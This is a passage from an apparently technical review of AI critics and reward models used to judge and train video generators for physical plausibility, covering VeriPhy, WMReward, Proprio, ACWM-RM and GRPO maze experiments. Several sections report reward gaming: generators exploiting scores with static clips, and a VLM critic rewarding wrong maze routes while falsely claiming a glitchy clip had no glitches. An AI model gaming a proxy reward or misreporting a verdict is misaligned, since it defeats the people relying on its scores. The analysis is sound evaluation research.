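The critic in the *Physis-Lang* loop (Lu, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) scores written descriptions of real videos, not generated videos. GPT-5.5 describes the causes, physical laws and effects in 20 videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checks whether the footage supports each claim and how many of 273 human-verified statements the descriptions cover. An agent uses the errors to revise GPT-5.5's instructions, and the loop repeats. On a separate set of 246 videos, a score combining accuracy and coverage rose from 78.6 to 87.8 over nine rounds. The system then uses an adapted version of the instructions to expand users' prompts for a video generator.

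Relying on facts that people have verified helps this critic, because no generated video can fool it. But researchers still need to show that better descriptions of real events lead to better generated events. Lu and colleagues tested this with the generator Cosmos3-Nano, keeping its weights frozen. With the instructions from rounds 1, 4, 8 and 9, it scored 64.17, 65.63, 65.83 and 67.29 on PhyGenBench, a benchmark of 160 physics prompts.

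The judge in that test was GPT-5.5, which replaced the benchmark's original evaluator. A GPT model had also written the expanded prompts, so the prompts and the grades may reflect the same mistakes about what an event should look like. The gain is also small, at 15 points in total across 160 videos, each graded from 0 to 3. If regenerating a video typically moved its grade by one point in either direction, chance alone would shift the total by about 13.

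Another result suggests that the critic was not the main source of improvement. Each expanded prompt comes with a second text describing implausible events for the generator to avoid, such as an object changing shape. The frozen generator scored 61.67 with plain prompts, 63.33 with the physics description added and 67.29 with both texts. The critic evaluated only the physics description during the loop, but most of the gain over plain prompts came from adding the second text.

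Lu and colleagues also retrained several generators on 183,000 real videos paired with the new descriptions. On a corrected version of Physics-IQ, which again compares videos with real recordings, Cosmos3-Nano rose from 40.23 to 43.41 and Wan 2.1 from 27.87 to 35.15. These gains are more convincing because the scores don't come from a VLM. But they combine the effects of better descriptions and extra training on footage chosen for its physics, and they don't involve a critic correcting generated clips.

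### VeriPhy's critic

The most informative test is in *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026), which reports that a loop's own critic and an outside rater disagreed when they scored the loop's videos.

The critic, VeriPhy, plans its checks before it receives any frames. A planner (Qwen3-VL-30B) splits the prompt into separate claims and chooses how to check each one. Specialized tools then track and count objects, read any text in the video and estimate depth. Eleven further measurements include how far an object travels and whether two objects touch. The VLM examines the frames itself only for claims that need interpretation, such as whether an event happened.

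Each claim is labelled supported, contradicted or unknown, and fixed rules then determine the verdict on the clip. The clip is "implausible" if any claim is contradicted and "plausible" if every claim is supported. Otherwise, the critic abstains. The option to abstain is valuable because a tool that loses track of a ball provides no evidence about how the ball moved.

One prompt required a dolphin to drop out of sight. VeriPhy detected the dolphin in all 121 frames and measured it moving upward by about twice its own radius, so both results contradicted the prompt. The VLMs described earlier, which misclassified a hovering dolphin as a jumping one, had no such measurements to correct the error.

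#### How good is it?

Xu and colleagues tested VeriPhy on 149 generated clips in which people had marked 304 flaws. The critic found 228 of them (75%). A single plain prompt asking the same Qwen model to list the flaws found 222 (73%). The prompt used one model call per clip, while VeriPhy used an average of 14.

Even that narrow lead may come from a second, stronger model rather than from the planning and measuring. In VeriPhy, this model reviews claims the first one has passed, and 83 of the 228 flaws VeriPhy found depended on it overruling the first. The plain prompt had no second model. Xu and colleagues accept that the number of flaws found doesn't distinguish their critic, and argue that its advantage is a record of evidence that a person can check and dispute. Such a record helps someone audit a verdict, but it doesn't make the verdict more accurate.

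The test also provides little evidence about false alarms or physics. Every clip had at least one flaw, so the test could not measure how often VeriPhy reports flaws in a clean clip. VeriPhy reported 871 flaws, and about a quarter matched one that a person had marked, though some of the others may be real flaws that the annotator missed. Most of the marked flaws were failures to follow the prompt, such as a missing action or the wrong number of objects. Only seven concerned physical motion, and VeriPhy found four of those. The physical measuring tools ran on 227 checks and abstained on 166.

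Xu and colleagues turned flaws the critic had missed into 33 written lessons and added these to the planner's instructions. On other clips, the critic then found 375 of 502 flaws, up from 340, though the number found in physical motion stayed at 9 of 15. The planner also went from about 10 claims per clip to 17, so part of the gain may come from making more claims.

Physion-Eval, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues in which people describe physical faults in generated clips, is a more relevant test. In an interim run, VeriPhy reported a fault matching the human description in only 18% of 543 faulty clips. A refinement loop that uses VeriPhy as its critic will probably leave most physical faults uncorrected.

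### One loop, two scores

The refinement test used Cosmos3-Nano, which was not used to develop VeriPhy, and 600 prompts from the VideoPhy-2 benchmark. When VeriPhy cited a failure, a language model used it to write a new prompt, and the generator made another video from the same starting noise. Otherwise, the prompt stayed the same. The loop ran for one round and finished for 589 clips.

It acted on 87 of them and raised VeriPhy's own score on 63. Of the 65 clips that VeriPhy had first called implausible, 49 became plausible. VideoPhy-2's automatic rater (AutoRater), which shares no component with VeriPhy, registered essentially no change:

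| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| VeriPhy's plausibility score, 0 to 1 | 0.797 | 0.862 |
| AutoRater's physical score, 1 to 5 | 3.59 | 3.58 |
| Clips with a physical score of 4 or more | 55.0% | 54.5% |
| AutoRater's score for matching the prompt, 1 to 5 | 3.12 | 3.13 |

Xu and colleagues leave open whether the rewrites improved something that VeriPhy can measure and the AutoRater can't, or raised VeriPhy's score without improving the clips.

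#### Did the outside rater miss a real gain?

The AutoRater's averages cover every clip, including the 502 whose prompts the loop didn't change. If all 87 clips with rewritten prompts had improved by a full point, the overall average would have risen by only 0.15. A quarter-point improvement would have added 0.04, which other small changes could easily hide. Xu and colleagues report results for the full set and a subset of hard prompts, but not for the 87 clips separately. Those results can't be calculated from the released records, which include the AutoRater's earlier scores for just 12 clips.

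A large gain would still be visible despite the dilution, though. A rise of 0.15 would be fifteen times the change in the table. The share of clips scoring 4 or more is a clearer test. If the AutoRater had moved the same 49 clips from below 4 to 4 or above, that share would have risen by about 8 percentage points, but it fell by half a point.

The before figure covers all 600 clips, while the after figure covers only the 589 that finished. They correspond to 330 and 321 clips scoring 4 or more. Even if all eleven missing clips had been among the 330, the net gain would be only two clips, so the AutoRater's scores don't reflect anything like 49 repairs.

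The AutoRater may be inaccurate. In a test by Pothiraj and colleagues on 100 VideoPhy-2 clips, its physical scores had a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings. At that correlation, its scores would probably reflect less than half of a real improvement. If people would rate the 87 clips one standard deviation better, its overall average might rise by about 0.06 standard deviations. Its result is therefore strong evidence against a large improvement of a kind it can detect, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

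Some repairs are clearly real. Xu and colleagues show four clips before and after the rewrite, including a frisbee that turned into a red ball in flight and a soccer ball that split in two. Both faults are gone in the new versions. But these examples had passed a frame-by-frame review, which excluded any rewrite that changed the scene or introduced a new fault, and most of the flagged clips failed that review.

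#### Did the score rise without better clips?

Part of the rise probably comes from chance. The loop picks out clips with bad scores, and some of those scores are low only by chance and would rise on a second scoring. The 502 clips with unchanged prompts give a rough idea of how often scores shift this way. Eight of them went from plausible to implausible, and 31 received a lower score. If repeated scoring doesn't change the total number of implausible verdicts on average, about eight clips should also go from implausible to plausible without any rewriting, which would account for about a sixth of the 49.

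Generating a new video also introduces chance. VeriPhy rated only 65 of the 589 first videos implausible, so 89% avoided that verdict. The prompts that failed are probably harder than average, but 75% of them produced a plausible clip after the rewrite, and second attempts without the rewrite might have done equally well. In that case, the new clips could really be better, but the improvement would come from trying again, and the critic would only have identified the failures.

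The rewriter can also make a scene easier, as it did in two of the four published successes. One user asked for a thrown hammer that bounces once. The new prompt starts with the hammer "poised in mid-air" and then releases it, so nobody has to throw it. Another user asked for a drop kick, in which a player drops the ball and kicks it as it lands. In the new prompt, the player kicks a stationary ball. Both changes remove the hardest part of the motion, much as PhyPrompt left the nail out of its hammer scene. The AutoRater's score for matching the prompt didn't fall, so either such changes are uncommon or the AutoRater doesn't detect them.

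It is also unclear how well VeriPhy's score reflects physics. On 200 VideoPhy-2 clips, VeriPhy's ratings of how well each clip matched its prompt agreed with people's rankings better than did the ratings from VideoScore2, another trained video critic (rank correlation 0.47 against 0.33). Xu and colleagues didn't make the same comparison for physics, because VeriPhy doesn't produce a physical rating on the human scale. The loop also seems to have used a somewhat different version of the critic. Under the rules described above, a single contradicted claim makes a clip implausible, yet 22 of the 87 clips had a cited failure and weren't judged implausible. An earlier part of the paper also says that no loop was run.

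The second explanation looks more likely for most of the 49 clips, though the first probably holds for a few, including some of the published examples. The AutoRater's result alone can't show which explanation is right, but it agrees with the authors' own finding that most flagged clips changed scene or gained a new fault.

### A test that would decide between the two explanations

Xu and colleagues propose most of the right experiment as future work. They would compare rewriting the prompt with blind resampling (generating again from the original prompt with different starting noise), giving both methods the same number of attempts. People would check whether each fault had gone, and a second check would look for new faults. A third method would correct the motion in a physics simulator and use the corrected motion to guide the generator directly.

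A test of the existing loop could start with the 87 clips it acted on. Each prompt would need the original clip, a blind second attempt and a clip made from the rewritten prompt. A fourth clip should come from a prompt that the same language model expanded without seeing the criticism, because the published rewrites turn one sentence into a long paragraph full of lighting and camera directions. Viewers who don't know which clip is which would judge the physics and, separately, how well each clip matches the user's original words.

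The decisive comparison is between the rewritten clips and the two versions made without criticism, because the loop selected the original clips for their bad scores, which makes them too easy to beat. If viewers must choose one clip from each of 87 pairs, they would need to prefer the rewritten clip in at least 54 (62%) for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. Detecting a preference of 55% would take roughly 400 pairs or more, or about 2,600 prompts at the rate this loop rewrites clips.

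If viewers preferred the rewritten clips while the AutoRater's scores still showed no difference, the criticism would have produced a real improvement that the AutoRater failed to detect. If the rewritten clips did no better than second attempts made without feedback, but both beat the originals, VeriPhy would be useful for rejecting bad clips, and its written feedback would add nothing. If viewers saw no improvement over the originals either, the 49 verdicts would have changed without the videos getting better.

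## Comparisons between vision-language critics and other scorers

Researchers can compare a critic with other scorers by keeping the generator fixed and changing only the scorer that selects among its clips. Two studies from 2026 used this method to test how well scorers judge physics, and in both, a VLM did worse than a scorer that doesn't produce text answers. A third study compared scorers on robot videos, then trained a generator with each scorer.

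### Scoring a clip by how predictable it is

WMReward, a scorer that Yuan and colleagues published in January 2026, uses the latent world model V-JEPA 2. This model predicts features of the coming frames (lists of numbers that summarize the scene) instead of pixels. It learns from real videos with some regions hidden. An encoder turns the visible regions into features, and a predictor fills in the features of the hidden ones. Nobody labels the videos as plausible or implausible. Predicting features is meant to teach the model how things move without requiring it to reproduce every visual detail.

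To score a generated clip, software slides a 16-frame window along it. V-JEPA 2 receives the first eight frames and predicts the features of the next eight. It then encodes the frames that the generator actually produced, and the mismatch is the "surprise":

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}} \big(1 - \cos(\hat{z}_k, z_k)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of windows, $\hat{z}_k$ is the prediction for window $k$, and $z_k$ is the encoding of what actually happens in the clip. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, so a perfectly predicted clip has a surprise of 0. If V-JEPA 2 predicts that the ball will bounce off the wall, the surprise rises when the ball passes through the wall instead. The surprise may not rise if the ball hangs motionless in front of the wall, because a still scene is easy to predict.

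The simplest use of the score is best-of-$N$ selection, which keeps the least surprising of $N$ clips. The score can also steer a clip during generation. At intervals during denoising, software estimates the finished clip, calculates which small change would lower its surprise and nudges the clip that way. Steering a single clip took about five times as long as ordinary generation and changed the benchmark score by at most 0.2 points. Combined with best-of-16 selection, steering changed the result by between −0.3 and +1.7 points, so most of the improvement came from selection.

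#### The comparison with VLMs

The VLM baselines were Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Each answered the strict 0-or-1 question described in the first section, and the logit of "1" served as the reward. Another baseline, VideoMAE, also scores surprise but predicts pixels instead of features. The table gives scores on Physics-IQ, the benchmark based on real recordings, when each scorer chose from 16 clips.

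| Generator and starting material | No selection | VideoMAE | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL | V-JEPA 2 surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLDM, image | 27.8 | 29.4 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 32.9 |
| MAGI-1, image | 29.8 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 30.2 | 36.6 |
| Wan 2.2, image | 38.3 | 37.9 | 37.6 | 38.5 | 44.4 |
| Sora 2, image | 42.3 | 42.9 | 38.7 | 42.5 | 46.4 |
| MAGI-1, three seconds of video | 55.2 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 54.4 | 60.3 |

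Selecting clips by surprise added four to seven points every time. Qwen3-VL's choices were about as good as taking the first clip, and Qwen2.5-VL's were worse in all five rows.

Much of the gain is in the timing of movement. For MAGI-1 starting from an image, the overlap between the areas of movement in the generated and real videos hardly changed when timing was ignored (0.252 to 0.253). When timing counted, the overlap rose from 0.146 to 0.239, whereas selection by Qwen2.5-VL lowered it to 0.093. The measure divides the overlap by the total area in which either video moves, so removing stray movement also raises it, and some of the improvement may come from clips with less movement.

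The benefit of sampling more clips levelled off early. With vLDM, surprise selection scored 31.9 when choosing among four clips and 32.9 among sixteen. The scores did not show the decline that theory predicts when rare clips fool a scorer, but sixteen clips may be too few to reveal it.

#### What five annotators preferred

Yuan and colleagues also had people compare ordinary clips with clips that the surprise score had both steered and selected. These are the shares of clear preferences that favored the latter:

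| Benchmark and generator | Physics | Visual quality | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-IQ, vLDM | 54.8% | 58.8% | 53.2% |
| Physics-IQ, MAGI-1 | 58.7% | 57.1% | 64.9% |
| VideoPhy, vLDM | 62.0% | 58.1% | 46.7% |
| VideoPhy, MAGI-1 | 69.6% | 66.7% | 51.4% |

The paper says these figures count each tie as half a win and that a second set, closer to 50%, leaves ties out. The labels must be swapped, because counting ties as half a win can only pull a share toward 50%. With ties included, the preference on physics is between 53.1% and 59.3%.

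These gains are modest. On Physics-IQ, the two sets of figures imply that only about 110 to 130 of the 198 annotations per generator indicated a preference on physics, too few to rule out an even split. The results are stronger on VideoPhy, where the clips are generated from text alone. Annotators also preferred the selected clips for their looks nearly as often as for their physics, and in one case more often. The paper acknowledges that surprise mixes physical plausibility with other perceptual factors. The annotators never compared these clips with ones a VLM had chosen, so the human study supports the surprise score but doesn't rank it against a VLM.

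V-JEPA 2 never receives the prompt, which is a problem when a clip is generated from text alone. It can favor clips that leave out the difficult part of a request, because they are easier to predict. According to VideoPhy's automatic evaluator, using V-JEPA 2 to select from eight MAGI-1 clips raised the share with good physics from 25.0% to 32.8% but lowered the share that matched the prompt from 54.4% to 45.3%. For Wan 2.2, the share with good physics rose by 2.8 points and the share that matched the prompt fell by 8.3 points.

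The method also did little for sudden events, such as a bottle overflowing or a lit match bursting a balloon. A score based on predictability is naturally weak here, because sudden events are hard to predict even when they are shown correctly.

### Using the generator to score itself

Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues (2026), in *Proprio*, dispense with a separate scorer. A video generator learns to remove noise from real footage, so it should be better at removing noise from a clip that resembles what it learned. Proprio turns this into a score:

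1. It takes the finished clip $z_0$, in the generator's compressed representation, and adds known noise $\epsilon$ to get a noisy version $z_t$.
2. The frozen generator predicts the direction from the clip to the noise. The right answer is $\epsilon - z_0$.
3. The squared error of that prediction is the residual, $\lVert \hat{v}_\theta(z_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - z_0) \rVert^2$, where $c$ is the prompt or starting image.
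4. Proprio repeats this at four noise levels with several draws of noise, and averages the results. The clip with the lowest average wins.

Medium noise works best. With very little noise, the clip is nearly intact and the prediction depends on local detail, and with a lot of noise, hardly anything specific to the clip remains. The best version overall also gives most of the weight to moving regions, since a static background provides little information about physics.

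Hassan and colleagues had four scorers choose from the same 16 candidates per prompt. The table averages the results over three generators (Wan 2.2 5B, a faster version of Wan 2.2 14B called Turbo, and HunyuanVideo 1.5). The two middle columns give the share of clips that passed on physics, and the last two give the share that passed on physics and also matched the prompt.

| Scorer | Physics-IQ | Physics, standard prompts | Physics, hard prompts | Both, standard prompts | Both, hard prompts |
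|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.8 | 67.1% | 51.1% | 51.6% | 20.9% |
| VLM (Qwen, 7B) | 30.7 | 70.5% | 50.9% | 53.3% | 21.7% |
| WMReward | 33.9 | 72.6% | 57.2% | 51.1% | 20.8% |
| Proprio | 34.2 | 74.3% | 60.9% | 54.1% | 23.9% |

Proprio clearly beats the VLM on physics. Its lead over WMReward on Physics-IQ is negligible, and the larger leads in the other columns were measured on 360 VideoPhy-2 prompts. Those scores presumably come from that benchmark's automatic rater, which agreed only moderately with people in the test by Pothiraj and colleagues.

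The human study used 64 pairs of clips and 330 responses. People chose the clip with the better Proprio score as more physically plausible in 67.3% of comparisons, but each pair set a clip that Proprio scored well against one it scored badly. The better clip would win less often against an average clip, which is the comparison that shows what a user gains from selection. The same study tested a refinement method that adjusts the generator's starting noise to lower the residual. People preferred the refined clip to the original for physics 66.7% of the time. For visual quality, they chose the selected or refined clips about half the time and divided the rest between the other clip and no preference.

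#### Does a self-score share the generator's blind spots?

A generator's score of its own clips can expose a failure that is unusual for that generator, but not one that it has learned as normal. When CogVideoX-5B showed wine pouring into a glass whose level hardly rose, the error may have been an ordinary outcome for that model. Its residual on such a clip could then be low, and a clip of a glass filling correctly might even score worse.

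The paper's most direct evidence is a test of 45 pairs of videos. Each pair had a real recording and a clip generated by Turbo Wan 2.2 of a similar scene, with an obvious physical fault such as a rigid object changing shape. Turbo Wan 2.2 then scored both. The real video scored better in 37 pairs (82%), so the generator's residual reveals many of its own errors. The faulty clip scored better in the other eight pairs.

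The test is easier for Proprio than selection would be, because a real recording differs from a generated clip in texture and lighting as well as physics, and any of these could affect the residual. In selection, all the candidates are generated. Hassan and colleagues don't report whether the eight misses share a type of fault. They also didn't have a second generator score the same clips, which would show how many errors come from self-scoring. They acknowledge that Proprio can't recover dynamics that the generator never learned.

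Proprio might succeed merely by choosing clips with less movement, so its choices were also compared with random ones among clips with similar amounts of movement. On Physics-IQ, Proprio still beat random choice by about seven points in the low- and high-movement groups, with no difference in the middle group. On VideoPhy-2, it gained 11 points for clips with little movement and 1.5 for medium clips, but did slightly worse than chance for clips with the most. Stillness therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, but for text prompts the benefit nearly disappears when there is a lot of movement.

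### Does the video follow the robot's actions?

Video from a robot's world model must also match the commanded action. If the command is to move the left gripper five centimeters forward, the video should show that movement, not just a plausible one. One way to check is to run an inverse dynamics model on the video and compare the actions it infers with the commanded ones. Engineers train these models on real footage, where arms don't bend and grippers don't pass through cups, so the inferred actions may be less reliable when generated video contains such errors.

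*ACWM-RM* (Hong, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this check still works on generated video. Its benchmark, AVM-Eval, has 67,200 pairs. In most of them, the video is real and the scorer must tell the recorded actions from altered ones, such as ones where the gripper closes too early or the arm misses the object by a few centimeters. In the other 13,300, the actions are the same and the scorer must pick the generated video that follows them better. The correct choice is the video that does better on nDTW, a measure of how closely the arm's path across the image matches its path in the real recording. The researchers kept only pairs with similar image quality.

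| Scorer | Real video, altered actions | Generated video, same actions |
|---|---|---|
| Best inverse dynamics model (EVA-IDM) | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Three other inverse dynamics models | 69.9–71.6% | 52.3–57.6% |
| ACWM-RM | 91.6% | 88.6% |

Guessing gives 50%, so three of the four inverse dynamics models were nearly useless on generated video. The two columns aren't equally hard, because altered actions are certain to be wrong, while nDTW ignores depth, wrist rotation and the gripper. But ACWM-RM's 88.6% shows a scorer can recover most of the labels.

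ACWM-RM is similar to the surprise score but uses a trained comparison. A predictor uses the earlier frames and the robot's actions to predict the features of the next frame. A small network, trained on 506,300 pairs to learn which differences matter, then compares the prediction with the outcome patch by patch. This training is essential. When Hong and colleagues kept the predictor fixed and replaced the network with a plain cosine comparison, much like WMReward's, accuracy was 85.4% on real video and 55.0% on generated video. WMReward's success at selecting physically plausible videos therefore doesn't extend to judging whether a video obeys a command.

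Some of ACWM-RM's advantage comes from training on generated videos from the same four world models used in the test. Without those videos in training, it scored 71.8% on generated pairs, hardly better than EVA-IDM. But the training data doesn't explain the whole advantage, because an inverse dynamics model with the same encoder and training pairs reached only 73.7%. On other robots and scenes, which the researchers tested only with altered actions, ACWM-RM scored 66.5% and the best inverse dynamics model scored 61.6%.

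#### Training a world model on each score

The researchers then fine-tuned the world model DreamDojo-2B with a version of GRPO, using one scorer at a time as the reward. On new tasks, they measured action-following with nDTW and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate physical consistency from 1 to 5.

| Reward | Action-following (nDTW × 100) | Physical consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.84 | 4.00 |
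| EVA-IDM | 13.21 | 3.92 |
| VLM (Qwen3-VL-30B) | 14.00 | 3.86 |
| Image similarity to the real video | 14.05 | 3.84 |
| ACWM-RM | 16.41 | 3.93 |

Training on EVA-IDM's score, which is meant to measure how well videos follow actions, made the videos follow them less well. Training on the VLM reward lowered the final rating for physical consistency by 0.14, even though the reward and the rating used the same prompts and criteria. Hong and colleagues suggest that the two VLMs disagree about what counts as consistent. The drop may be partly chance, since repeated runs vary by about 0.1, but there is no sign of improvement.

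None of the rewards improved the physics of the generated videos. ACWM-RM roughly preserved it, but the researchers acknowledge that their reward doesn't directly target violations such as one object passing through another. A video in which the gripper follows its commanded path through a cup could therefore earn a high score.

### Which scorer wins on which measure?

V-JEPA 2's surprise score and Proprio are both better than the VLMs at picking the clip with the best physics, and neither is clearly better than the other. ACWM-RM is the best at judging how well a clip follows a robot's actions.

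The VLM does better when clips are judged on both physics and how well they match the prompt. In the *Proprio* tests, the clips WMReward chose passed both checks no more often than randomly chosen ones, because worse prompt matching offset their gains in physics. The VLM beat WMReward on this combined measure in five of six comparisons, by one to five points. Proprio beat the VLM in five of six, by similar margins. A user who asks for a thrown hammer that bounces wants both realistic physics and a clip that matches the request, so the case against VLM critics is weaker than it looks from the physics scores alone.

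The VLMs that chose among clips were also weak examples of VLM critics. Yuan and colleagues asked 7B and 8B models one general question, the kind that gave near-chance results in *PhysicsLENS*, where a list of specific faults worked better. Neither selection study tried such a list, a frontier model or a critic trained on human labels, such as PhyJudge-9B. Nor did either test scorers based on explicit measurements or rules, such as VeriPhy's tracking tools or the rule-based rewards for maze videos in the next section. The studies therefore show that a small VLM with a vague question selects clips poorly, but not that VLMs in general do.

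#### Do the alternatives hold up under heavier optimization?

None of the selection tests optimized hard against a scorer. The largest search covered 16 clips, and Proprio's refinement took ten steps, adjusting only the average and spread of the starting noise in each channel. Training a generator on a score optimizes against it much harder. *PAVXploreRL* (2026), which trains on V-JEPA scores, warns that the reward tends to favor static, good-looking predictions. To counter this, it has V-JEPA 2 also predict what would happen if the robot did nothing, and lowers the score of any video that matches that prediction.

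*PhysForce* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a generator can exploit the reward with still videos or visual artifacts. It adds a gate that discards any clip with too little or too much movement, unstable frames or poor image quality, and trains only on the rest. The need for these repairs suggests that replacing a VLM with a latent world model changes which mistakes a generator can exploit but doesn't prevent exploitation. Rewards that don't use V-JEPA can also favor stillness. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) finds that existing rewards generally encourage sharp, steady clips with little motion, and often miss objects that slide or pass through each other. A cup that sinks smoothly through a shelf moves a moderate amount, looks sharp and doesn't flicker, so it would probably pass the gate in *PhysForce*, and only the surprise score could catch it.

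## Experiments that train a video generator on a critic's score

In a rewriting loop, a critic's mistake usually spoils one clip, but in training it carries over to every later clip. Suppose one clip in fifty has a flaw that earns a high score. If each update raised the odds of that flaw by 1%, it would appear in about half of all clips after 400 updates. Training experiments run for hundreds or thousands of updates, whereas the rewriting loops tested earlier mostly ran for fewer than ten rounds.

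### How one false positive changes a generator

GRPO is the most common method in these experiments. PhyPrompt's version, given earlier, only subtracts the group's average from each reward. Versions for video generators usually also divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for clip $i$, $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and $A_i$ is the clip's advantage. A video generator normally turns the same starting noise into the same clip, so these methods add fresh noise during denoising to get different clips to compare.

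Suppose the generator makes four clips of the ball and the wall, and dust hides the fault in the last one:

| Clip | What happens | Critic's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ball bounces | 0.5 | −1.00 |
| 2 | The ball bounces | 0.6 | −0.33 |
| 3 | The ball bounces | 0.6 | −0.33 |
| 4 | The ball passes through the wall behind a puff of dust | 0.9 | +1.67 |

The update makes the fourth clip more likely and all three correct bounces less likely. Advantages within a group always add up to zero, so a false positive with the top score also lowers the advantages of the good clips in its group. Limits on the updates, like those in PhyPrompt, slow the drift, but a flaw that keeps getting the top score will still become more common.

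### Mazes with a known solution

The clearest failure comes from a task where software can check the answer. In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the video generator Wan 2.2 5B to solve mazes. Given a picture of a maze, the generator has to show an object, such as a colored ball, moving from the start to the goal. The researchers first trained it on videos of correct solutions, then continued with GRPO, using eight generated clips per maze.

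In one experiment, the reward came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was asked whether the video solved the maze correctly. In others, it came from software that compared the ball's route with the known solution. These are the results on regular grid mazes:

| Training | Follows the best route exactly | Reaches the goal | Share of the route completed before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution videos only | 33.3% | 76.4% | 60.6% |
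| GRPO, VLM reward | 11.1% | 55.6% | 42.4% |
| GRPO, reward for an exact match only | 58.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| GRPO, full path reward | 61.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% |

The percentages imply 72 test mazes, so training on the VLM's score cut the number of exact solutions from 24 to 8. Training on the path reward instead raised it to 44.

Liu and colleagues report that the generator learned to move the ball along plausible but wrong paths. They say the VLM scored these clips highly because it responded to smooth, purposeful motion and didn't check the route. Their published example shows a different, serious error. The VLM gives a perfect 1.0 to a clip with visible glitches, and its output includes the false statement that there are none.

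The paper also doesn't report how the VLM's scores changed during training. The generator clearly got worse, but gaming also requires the proxy score to rise, and we can only infer that it did. Random errors mostly just slow training, so the decline more likely came from the VLM consistently overscoring some kind of wrong clip. The experiment tested only this small VLM, and a stronger one might have judged the mazes better.

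#### A reward that checks the route

To calculate the path reward, tracking software follows the ball from its position in the first frame. The reward has three parts:

$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{EM}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{PR}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{MF}}$$

- $R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 if every step matches the best route and 0 otherwise.
- $R_{\text{PR}}$ is the share of the route that the ball completes before its first mistake.
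- $R_{\text{MF}}$ measures how much of the maze's background stays the same throughout the video. It lowers the reward if the generator removes a wall to clear the way.

Suppose the best route has ten steps and the ball goes wrong at the seventh. The reward is 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. If the ball moves smoothly down the wrong corridor from the first step, the reward is only the 0.2 for leaving the maze intact, because the formula doesn't reward smooth motion.

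In Liu and colleagues' table, the generator trained with the exact-match reward alone solved 42 of the 72 mazes, two fewer than with the full reward. Most of the improvement came from checking the route at all. These results don't support their claims that credit for partial progress is critical and that rewarding exact matches alone gives limited improvement.

#### Where the path reward fell short

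The paper states that the path reward improved results on every type of maze, but one type got worse:

| Maze type | Exact route, before GRPO | Exact route, after | Background preserved, before | Background preserved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 33.3% | 61.1% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| Curved paths | 56.9% | 47.9% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Traps to avoid | 38.9% | 90.3% | 93.3% | 94.9% |
| 3D | 65.3% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 95.6% |
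| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 4.2% | 30.6% | 94.1% | 73.0% |

In Sokoban, the generator solved more puzzles but preserved the scene much less well. Its total reward, calculated from the published averages, still rose from about 0.42 to 0.47. A weighted sum can rise while one part falls, even when software measures every part accurately. Liu and colleagues say the drop in scene preservation needs further investigation.

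The skill also did not transfer to trap mazes with a new visual style, where the share of exact solutions fell from 90.3% to zero. The 3D solver, however, still reached 79.2% on new styles.

The maze evaluation uses the same kind of measurements as the reward. This is less worrying than reusing a VLM's score, because following the right route is the actual goal, but if the tracker wrongly measured a clip as following the route, both the reward and the test result would rise. The paper's robot navigation experiment has a more independent test. The reward in that experiment compared the generated frames with a real recording from a four-legged robot, using features from a frozen image model. The test reconstructed the robot's path from the generated video and measured its distance from the real path. Position errors were roughly half those of the original generator.

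Both rewards need a known answer, either a solved maze or a reference recording. The generator must also succeed occasionally before training starts. When Liu and colleagues skipped the solution videos and applied GRPO directly, the share of exact solutions stayed at zero. Software could track the ball and check which side of the wall it ended on, but someone would have to write a new check for tea pouring into a cup.

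### When several scores compete

Most prompts have no known solution, so engineers often train on the sum of several critic scores. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this fails. The generator can raise one score at the expense of another, and the scores can become too similar to distinguish the clips in a group.

The TaRoS paper gives the example of a generator that raises its motion score with flicker or camera shake, which makes the video look worse. To measure such trade-offs, the paper uses VideoAlign, a trained VLM critic that gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. The 1.3B version of Wan 2.1 was trained on these scores with DanceGRPO, an existing method that adds them with fixed weights. The last row of the table gives the results for TaRoS, the paper's own method.

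| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.448 | 0.291 | −1.914 |
| Fixed weights (DanceGRPO) | 3.412 | 0.302 | −1.172 |
| TaRoS | 3.501 | 0.309 | −0.711 |

With fixed weights, the visual quality score fell while the scores for motion and prompt matching rose. The fall was small, and the table doesn't include error ranges. Prompt matching improved the most, so this run is weak evidence for a trade-off specifically between visual quality and motion.

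Scores on VBench, a benchmark that wasn't part of the reward, are broader evidence that the reward misdirected the training. After training on VideoAlign with fixed weights, the generator did better on its critic's measure of prompt matching, but its total VBench score hardly changed, going from 79.58 to 79.46. Within VBench, its aesthetic score fell from 60.9 to 59.0, and its score for placing objects correctly relative to each other fell from 68.1 to 62.9.

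#### When every clip gets nearly the same score

Li and colleagues call the second problem reward saturation. As training continues, the critic gives the clips in a group increasingly similar scores, and the GRPO formula magnifies the remaining differences. If the four ball clips had scored 0.74, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78, their advantages would be the same as before (−1.00, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67). Differences of a few hundredths, which could easily be noise, would affect the generator's training as much as a real difference in quality.

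In the published training curves, rewards from VideoAlign level off and then swing up and down. A much larger critic, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, delayed the problem but didn't prevent it.

TaRoS changes how much each score counts, separately for every group of clips. The weight $w_j$ of score $j$ depends on a utility $g_j$:

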